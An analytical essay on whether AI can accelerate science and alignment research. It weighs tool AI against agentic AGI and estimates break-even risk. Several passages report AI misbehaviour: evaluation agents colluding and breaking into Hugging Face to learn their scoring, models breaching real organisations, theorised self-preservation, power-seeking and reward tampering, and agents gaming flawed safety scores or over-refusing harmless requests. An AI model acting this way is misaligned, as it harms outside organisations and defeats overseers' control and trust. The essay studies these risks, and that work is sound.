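The most successful example of AI drug design so far, zasocitinib, had a well-chosen target. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the pill, which treats the skin disease psoriasis, as designed with AI. It blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a pill already on the market, so people knew that blocking this protein could help patients. In the direct comparison, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA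 with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two earlier Phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90%, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, says the FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

Such a large effect takes very few patients to prove, yet Takeda submitted results from nearly 3,000. Regulators also want to know about rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, about 3,000 people must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. So an excellent drug may still need large trials, unless regulators accept more risk, as they reasonably might for a deadly cancer.

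Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose the target. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI picked both the molecule and the protein it blocks. The drug is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but many drugs have done well in small trials and failed in larger ones.

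### Whether AI could slow science down

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might slow science. Scientists publish about 500 times as many papers a year as they did in 1900, but by the available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox". They cite the work of Bloom and colleagues on research productivity, and a finding by Park and colleagues that the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant while papers have multiplied. They also cite Matt Clancy, who found that the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

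They admit these measures have flaws. Park's measure doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. Clancy's could mislead too, because Nobel committees award a limited number of prizes each year. If great discoveries came faster, the queue would get longer, and his figure would fall even though science was speeding up.

One explanation they favour is that the sheer number of papers does harm by itself. Nobody can read them all, so scientists fall back on the ones that are already famous, and new ideas go unnoticed. AI that helps people write more papers would make this worse. AI also makes it easier to make mistakes. Their survey found that misused machine learning had led to errors affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review by Roberts and colleagues of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools.

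They also worry that AI will keep bad theories alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their paths. A system that only predicts could keep adding similar corrections forever. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million orbits, and it predicted them very well without learning the law of gravity. But better prediction also helped to replace Earth-centred astronomy, since Kepler's Sun-centred tables were far more accurate than earlier ones.

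Their most interesting example is the mathematician William Thurston. As a young man, he proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other people left the field while interesting questions were still open. He had already proved the results that earn credit, and his write-ups were too hard for newcomers to learn from. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once, and the long machine-written proofs of 2026 make this worry less hypothetical.

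A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders it criticises are forecasting something very different. This is a fair defence of AGI, because a system that understood its own results could build on them without waiting for people to catch up. The reply doesn't help the case for researchers with narrow AI, who would have to understand the results themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that understanding matters less where people mainly want an outcome, such as a good weather forecast, and that AI could help by finding errors in papers.

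### From mathematics to medicine

The time it takes to test an idea is a rough guide to what limits a field. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in Lean without waiting for outside events, so thought is almost the only limit. Even there, the bottleneck is shifting, because people still have to understand the proofs that the computer has accepted.

In 1910, physicists already had most of the observations they needed for general relativity but lacked Einstein's idea. Particle physicists now have many ideas but too few measurements, so even a brilliant new theory might go untested until a bigger accelerator is built.

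Experiments in chemistry and cell biology take hours, days or weeks, and robots can run many at once. A virtual biologist could gain the most in these fields, since it would learn from its mistakes many times a year and could look for quicker ways to test its ideas.

Medicine depends far more than mathematics on slow trials, and ageing is the extreme case. The ageing researcher on LessWrong wanted treatments in time for people alive today, which leaves about a century. If each trial has to follow people for 25 years, that is enough time for four trials in a row, however intelligent the AI that designs them. A reliable biomarker of ageing would allow far more trials, but finding out whether it was reliable would take up some of that century.

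## Research on AI alignment as a test case

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to tell whether they have succeeded, whereas a computer can check a proof and a trial can test a drug. This makes the field a hard case whether people rely on narrow AI or AGI.

AI alignment research fails all three of Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits a narrow system. Researchers disagree about what the central problems are, so nobody can define a space of solutions to search. They have no data on systems far smarter than people, because no such systems exist. The objective is unclear too. Developers most want to know how a powerful system would behave if it could do serious harm, and they can't safely test this.

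An AGI might cope with the difficulties of alignment research, but researchers would have to trust it. A biologist can use an AGI she doesn't trust, because she can test the drug it suggests on cells, but an alignment researcher would depend on the AGI for evidence about whether people can trust systems like it.

### Wentworth on users who don't know what to ask

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green or transparent ink. The expert can't draw them, and the client doesn't know enough to see why. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position, however clever the AI is, because they won't know what they need, what to ask or which requests make sense.

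In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their boss trusts the answer. But although the model hasn't lied, it has only predicted what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer isn't evidence about how the plan will turn out. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

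The same ignorance affects training. Developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, and if they can't distinguish expert work from convincing nonsense, they will reward both. They also won't notice the mistake, so they can't fix it by trial and error.

In an earlier post in the same series, he is almost as doubtful about weaker tools, such as search engines and coding assistants. He thinks they could plausibly double the speed of alignment research, or at best multiply it by five or ten, but he expects most people who build them to solve the wrong problem because they have never worked on the hard parts of alignment. He needs hours or days to code an experiment, but weeks or months to work out which experiment would be useful. If coding takes two days and choosing the experiment takes two months, even a perfect coding assistant saves only about 3% of the time.

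Wentworth agrees with the bystander on LessWrong that choosing questions is the bottleneck, but this makes him less hopeful about AGI. People who don't know the right questions have more to gain from an AGI that can choose them, but they will also find it harder to tell whether its questions are good.

A review posted under the essay on outsourcing replies that people can often check an idea they could never have come up with. Otherwise, somebody who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than somebody who hadn't. This is a good reply where checking is fairly reliable, as in mathematics. The reviewer admits that it helps less if a reckless company follows whatever reckless plan its own AI suggests.

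Wentworth's argument also applies to human experts. Executives who know little about alignment will struggle to judge their own researchers' work, so the argument gives them no particular reason to prefer people to an AGI. It supports his recommendation that they learn more about alignment, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

### Two plans from 2023

"Cyborgism", a February 2023 LessWrong essay by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher known as janus, proposes that people steer language models that have no goals of their own. The person decides where the work is going and keeps it coherent, while the model supplies ideas the person wouldn't have had. For instance, a researcher might have the model continue a paragraph in ten ways, pick the two most interesting, and have it continue those.

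This avoids some of Wentworth's problem, because the user is a researcher who stays involved at every step. If Byrnes is right that invention requires an agent, the researcher is that agent, and the work goes at the researcher's pace. But a researcher who misunderstands the problem may keep picking continuations that fit the misunderstanding.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a more ambitious plan, in which a new team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The first automated researcher didn't have to be smarter than a person, so the plan relied on running many copies of it at high speed.

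OpenAI had three ideas for making this researcher trustworthy. AI systems would help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The last idea seems especially useful, though the team can only test for kinds of misalignment that somebody has thought of.

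The team published its first paper that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). The paper studied whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, before anyone could find out whether its plan would work.

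Leike moved to Anthropic, where work on the idea continued. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which he wrote with Wen, Qiu and others, describes AI agents that worked on the problem from that first paper. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and, according to the paper, outperformed human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and the score, which measures how much of the strong model's potential survives training by a weak teacher.

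### Why honest agents could still mislead

An automated researcher could be useless or dangerous without intending harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding which research directions deserve resources. If people train an agent to produce work they approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they don't notice.

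They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers initially give a new model a 50% chance of scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Ten studies then each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

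Other sciences have survived plenty of bad judgement because later work corrected it. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, and gave it up after experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe could release it before anyone finds the mistake.

### Agents against ten known failures

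Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
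| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
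| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again.

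The score for each test is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. If training raises a model from 60% to 80%, it closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the scores from three to five tests for each failure, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on one of the tests.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the trained models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check on general ability was too coarse to reject these drops, so Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities"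 is too strong.

In the result most relevant to OpenAI's old plan, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent improved it using the same kind of audit that was then used to score it, which may inflate the result.

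### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be somewhat too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

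The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Someone able to run even a few experiments might have noticed that one test wasn't improving and fixed it. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but it also says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods centered on training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure.

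In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without one. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This suggests that the agents don't need a person to choose their method, at least when they can look for one in the literature. They may still depend on human ideas, because people wrote most of that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published approach.

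### Who set the questions

People made the important choices before the agents started. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers had already studied them widely and a released model might plausibly have them. They selected tests that other researchers had built, and read examples from each one to check that it measured the right thing. They decided how to combine the scores and which losses of general ability to reject. The agents did choose some of the research questions when they picked training methods, but they knew which test scores they had to improve.

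One side experiment shows how much those choices mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single test for prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, many of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse harmless requests too, and they failed only because the researchers had thought to check for this. The agents were very good at improving whatever score they were given, but people had to make sure it was a good measure.

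Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful about the scope of their claim. The original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the later one drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures. The narrower title describes the evidence fairly, since the agents made fast progress on questions that people had already set, but the study gives little evidence about whether the agents could have set those questions themselves.

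Anthropic points out that some failures are so rare or so new that no test for them exists, so an agent that works by improving test scores cannot address them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation. This would be a much better test of whether AI can choose alignment questions, because researchers could compare the predictions with the failures that actually appeared.

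## The risk of losing control, and whether AI can be kept narrow

The agents in Anthropic's study raised whatever score people gave them, even when it measured safety poorly. That did little harm, because they were training a small model inside a test. An agent that pursues a flawed score with access to laboratories, money or other people's computers could do serious damage, and could also have a reason to keep people from correcting it. This risk is the main argument for doing science without AGI. The argument's strength depends on how large the risk is, and on whether people who choose narrow AI tools can keep them from turning into agents.

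### Why autonomy and generality are riskier together

Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to find as many compounds as possible that kill a resistant bacterium. There could always be another compound to find, so extra computing power would help, as would a password to a neighbouring laboratory's machines, while a shutdown would end the search. The agent therefore has a reason to gain computing power and avoid being shut down, even though nobody told it to do either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls such aims instrumental goals, and argues that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal the agent starts with.

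An agent that takes many steps without approval has many chances to act on such an aim. If, for illustration, one step in a thousand crosses a line its overseers care about, the agent has a 63% chance of crossing at least one in a thousand steps. A person who approved every step could stop most of these steps, but would slow the agent to human speed.

Generality matters because the agent has to know that a resource exists and how to get it. More computing power might improve AlphaFold's predictions too, but AlphaFold has no concept of a password and can only output structures. A general-purpose agent can write programs and emails, and its training data covers computer security and the people who run it.

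Developers could avoid the problem by giving the agent exactly the right goal, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. They may leave something out, which researchers call goal misspecification. Bleach kills bacteria, so a laboratory that forgot to ask for compounds that are safe to swallow might get a list of poisons. The agent may also learn the wrong goal from good examples, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If every compound in its training data was already an approved drug, an agent that aimed only to kill bacteria would behave just like one that also aimed to protect patients, until someone gave it new compounds. A third possibility is reward tampering, where the agent takes control of whatever scores it. Bengio's paper cites a proof that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward, if the agent can manage it.

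That proof is about an ideal maximiser, and it is unclear how closely today's models resemble one. A model that learned mostly from human text may pursue its goals inconsistently, which would make it less likely to carry out a long-term scheme but also harder to predict.

The paper also lists ways to reduce the risk. Developers can narrow what an agent knows, restrict its actions, limit how far ahead it can plan, or have another system check what it proposes. Narrowness is therefore only one possible safeguard, and a very general system that never acts might also be safe.

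### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

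On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack fits the theory fairly well. Nobody had asked the agents to investigate the scoring, but knowing how it worked could help them get a better score, and they broke into another company's systems to find out. None of these agents was an AGI, so a laboratory that avoids AGI still accepts some control risk if it lets a general-purpose agent run thousands of experiments unsupervised. People may also notice too late to prevent the damage. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

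Neither case shows that an AGI would escape human control, though. The companies had asked the agents to break into something as part of a hacking test, and Anthropic had set up its tests badly. An agent that analyses cell images might never do anything similar. OpenAI also moved to contain its agents once it found out. A more capable system might have been harder to detect or contain, but we can't tell from these incidents how much harder.

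### What people could do with narrow AI

Narrow AI can do serious harm without any agent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that specialised systems could help more people make new and more lethal biological weapons, or enable vast swarms of autonomous drones.

A small change can make a useful AI tool dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to design drugs, described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) how they rewarded their program for toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including a known nerve agent. They didn't make any of the molecules, and turning one into a weapon would still take much more work.

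Biological design tools, which design proteins and other biological parts, could be worse because diseases spread. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argues that language models could let more people cause harm, while design tools could increase the harm a skilled person can cause. Companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, which is one of the main safeguards. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins in ways the checking software often missed. They helped fix the software before publishing, and the new version caught most, but not all, of the rewritten toxins.

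These tools pose almost no risk of loss of control, because they don't pursue goals. But keeping AI narrow doesn't stop people from misusing it, and nobody can recall a tool once its developers have published it. Building AGI wouldn't remove this danger, since people would still have the narrow tools and AGI could help them misuse those tools. AGI might also help develop vaccines and better checks. Most of the misuse risk therefore exists with or without AGI, and only the part that AGI would add or remove should count for or against building it.

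Narrow systems can also fail without anyone misusing them. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss was a disaster for the firm, but the software could only trade, which limited the damage.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Suppose AGI would bring a set of discoveries T years sooner than researchers with other tools would, and that having those discoveries is worth B a year. Building it then gains TB. If building it also adds a probability p of losing something worth V, the expected loss is pV. The gain and the loss are equal when

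p = TB/V

If the added risk is higher than this, waiting is better. With T = 10, the break-even risk depends on V as follows:

| Value of what would be lost (V) | Break-even risk (p) |
|---|---|
| 40 years of B | 25% |
| 400 years of B | 2.5% |
| 1,000 years of B | 1% |
| 1,000,000 years of B | 0.001% |

The formula slightly favours building AGI, because it counts the ten-year gain even if everything is lost. Correcting this lowers the 25% figure to 20% and hardly changes the others.

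The first row might describe someone with 40 years to live who thinks the discoveries would be worth as much as everything else in life. If the discoveries made each year only 10% better, those 40 years would be worth 400 years of B, and the break-even risk would be 2.5%.

B should include only what AGI adds to the other tools. If researchers with narrow AI and general-purpose models would get 80% of the benefit just as soon, B falls to a fifth of its original value, and the 25% becomes 5%. Likewise, p should include only the added risk. If another company would build an equally dangerous AGI next month anyway, one company's decision to build adds almost no risk.

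Waiting can be risky too. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that a successful AGI would prevent, a ten-year wait adds about a 1% risk of that catastrophe. The break-even risk in the third row would then double to about 2%.

Nobody can measure p. Bengio's paper cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%. These are opinions, and they are about something more powerful than a human-level AGI. People who agree about the danger could still disagree about what to do, because a 10% risk would be acceptable in the first row of the table and far too high in the others.

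### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom gets a much higher figure. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone would therefore increase life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

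which is true for any risk below about 97%. He compares this to a patient with severe heart disease who accepts a dangerous operation because the disease will otherwise be fatal.

Most of the difference arises because he compares launching superintelligence with never building it. If people could instead wait ten years and then launch it with no risk, about 22% of them would die during the wait at his assumed death rate, and launching now would be better only if the risk were below about 21%. If waiting only halved the risk, that threshold would rise to about 35%.

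His more detailed models let the risk fall as safety research advances. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and has little benefit if it hardly improves. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have an actual AGI to study. For many of the cases he models, he therefore recommends developing AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

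This plan requires people to keep a finished AGI under control while they test it. The July agents were also being tested when they reached Hugging Face. Bostrom himself says that testing helps only if the people in charge act on the results, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% figure also assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, even compared with never building it. An AGI no smarter than a person might be closer to this case, because its treatments would still have to go through slow trials.

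If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. The chance of dying during that wait would be lower than the chance of dying in ten years at today's death rates. So if narrow AI succeeds in medicine, people will have less reason to hurry towards AGI.

### Who counts, and whether waiting keeps the option open

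Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this view is correct or one he would endorse all things considered. If future generations count, V becomes enormous. Counting a million years of future benefits lowers the break-even risk to 0.001%, and humanity could last much longer. Almost any delay that made AGI safer would then be worthwhile, provided that waiting didn't create a comparable risk.

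Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. His reaction is understandable, because readers may remember the 97% figure and forget whom it leaves out. But ignoring people who are ill today would also be a serious omission.

Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about how much risk to accept. If the alternative is a safe launch in ten years, someone with about nine years to live should accept a risk of up to about 67% to launch now, while someone with 60 years left should accept only about 15%. These figures assume a constant risk of dying, which is crude for old people. The ageing researcher on LessWrong told readers to do their own calculation, but they can't each act on their own result, because an AGI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had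 preferred to wait.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. Better safety methods might therefore not always reduce the danger, because they could lead such people to launch AGI sooner.

Waiting keeps the option of AGI open for humanity, as Aguirre argues, though not for people who die in the meantime. But the option could get worse if only careful developers wait. A pause that applied to everyone would avoid this but would be much harder to arrange.

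### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tool AI

Waiting also assumes that people can use tools without turning them into agents. Holden Karnofsky argued that this should be fairly easy in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. A LessWrong user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore it, and tricking the user would serve no purpose.

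Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. When a tool needs more data, it can list that data and the reasons for needing it, and a person can decide whether to collect it.

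Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that this sounds simple in English but would be complicated to build. An AGI couldn't check every possible plan, just as Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, so it would need a method for deciding which plans to consider. It would also need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, and a way to explain its answer. Each of these could go wrong. For example, a program designed to make users happy with its plans might learn to give them pleasing explanations instead of accurate ones.

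He also doubted that users could check the answers. In his example, a tool outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, but people can't work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. However, AlphaFold can now predict the fold, and biologists could always have made the protein and measured its shape. A plan for reorganising medical research would be much harder to check, because its effects might take decades to appear.

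Yudkowsky's third objection was that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's permission, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's best plan may involve an agent. If someone asks a very capable tool how to achieve a goal with the resources available, the tool is itself one of those resources, so it might correctly advise the user to give it more freedom to act.

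Early chat models supported Karnofsky's view better than many of his critics would have expected. They were quite general, answered questions, and did nothing between requests. Companies then deliberately turned them into agents by connecting them to other software. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, rather than research into giving agents friendly goals.

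### Gwern on why agents replace tools

Gwern's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The faster the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. People may also stop being useful for checking a program's decisions. In chess contests that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including slips with the mouse.

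He also argues that agency makes a system better at thinking. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed number. Similarly, an AI that chooses which data to study, and how long to think about each problem, can learn more from the same resources. He adds that an agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

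This last argument shows that an agent could perform as well as a tool, but not that it would be as safe, because an agent may act when its users wanted only an answer. Many of the other gains from agency require very little freedom. A program that picks which of 500 compounds to test next is choosing its own data, but it can only name a compound. Laboratories could therefore get some of the benefits of agency without giving a system open-ended goals or internet access.

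His economic argument is harder to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want this. It also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more agentic, even if nobody intends it. If so, a company that wants to sell only tools may have to make them weaker than its competitors' products.

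### Law, liability and limits on computing power

Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there". That is probably true, but laws often withstand such pressure for a long time. Airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators don't let them. Countries have also mostly prevented human cloning, though the potential profits from cloning were never close to those people expect from AGI.

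Liability law could make dangerous agents less profitable. In an invented example, an agent saves a company £1 million a year compared with a tool, but has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing £2 billion of damage. The expected damage is £2 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company with only £100 million can't pay more than that. Its expected cost is £100,000 a year, so it would still choose the agent unless the law also required it to buy insurance. Liability law also couldn't be enforced if an AI killed everyone.

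Governments could try to prevent that case by limiting computing power. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and chips are much easier to track than ideas. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to help decide which general-purpose models need extra safety measures, but it doesn't ban models above that threshold. Aguirre would go further and cap the computing power anyone can use.

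A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that required 32 times the legal limit today would fit within it in five years. A cap also limits what a model is capable of more than how people use it. Anyone with a permitted model can turn it into an agent by adding software, which takes very little computing power. So a cap would probably be better at delaying superintelligence than at keeping today's models from becoming agents. A cap strict enough to do both might also rule out the general-purpose models behind the mathematical results of 2026.

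### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a general AI without agency, called Scientist AI. It would model the world and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but it wouldn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes three uses for it: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers build smarter systems more safely.

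In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI predictor by first separating what people say from what is true. If a company's website says that its drug is safe, the training data would record only that the company made this claim. That the drug is safe would be a separate statement, and the system would have to estimate the probability that it is true from all the evidence. This is meant to avoid the problem in Wentworth's example, where a language model predicts what someone would say about a plan instead of whether the plan will work.

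The system, called the Predictor, would learn to approximate the probabilities that Bayesian updating would give. For harder questions, a second part would suggest intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof, and the Predictor would assess each one. The Predictor would train on a fixed set of data, and developers would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. An ordinary chatbot may learn to flatter people because they rate flattering answers highly, but the Predictor would get no such feedback. Before releasing an answer, other software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the release was to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

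Such a system could help choose experiments without wanting any particular result. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. If both predict that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, measuring blood pressure won't help distinguish them. If only one predicts that the drug will reduce inflammation, measuring inflammation would be much more informative. The Predictor could estimate the probability of each theory and of each result under that theory, and a simple program could use these estimates to rank the experiments. If Byrnes is right that invention requires an agent, a scientist would still have to supply the theories.

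The safety argument rests on a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to get 30 particular judgements wrong, and each had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, only about one in a billion Predictors would be dangerous. If training made dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most about one in a million.

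Those numbers are invented, and the mistakes might not be independent. One shared flaw, such as a poor understanding of how diseases spread, could cause all 30 errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should be small, but they haven't measured either for a real system. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

The project is still at an early stage. The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but no finished method. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Scientist AI, presented the work as a new mathematical framework in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. Nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI would be as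 useful to researchers as the models they already have.

The most common objection is that turning the Predictor into an agent would be a small step. LawZero counts goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system) among the three pillars of agency, and a programmer could add both with a separate program. It would list possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Carrying out the action is the step that separates an agent from a tool in Karnofsky's distinction.

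Bengio and colleagues agree that people could use the Predictor as part of an agent. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action for harm. A careless laboratory could remove that check, so the Scientist AI can't solve the problem of competition that Gwern describes. It could still make the problem easier for governments, because a law can forbid developers from building an agent on purpose but can't stop them from building one without realising it.
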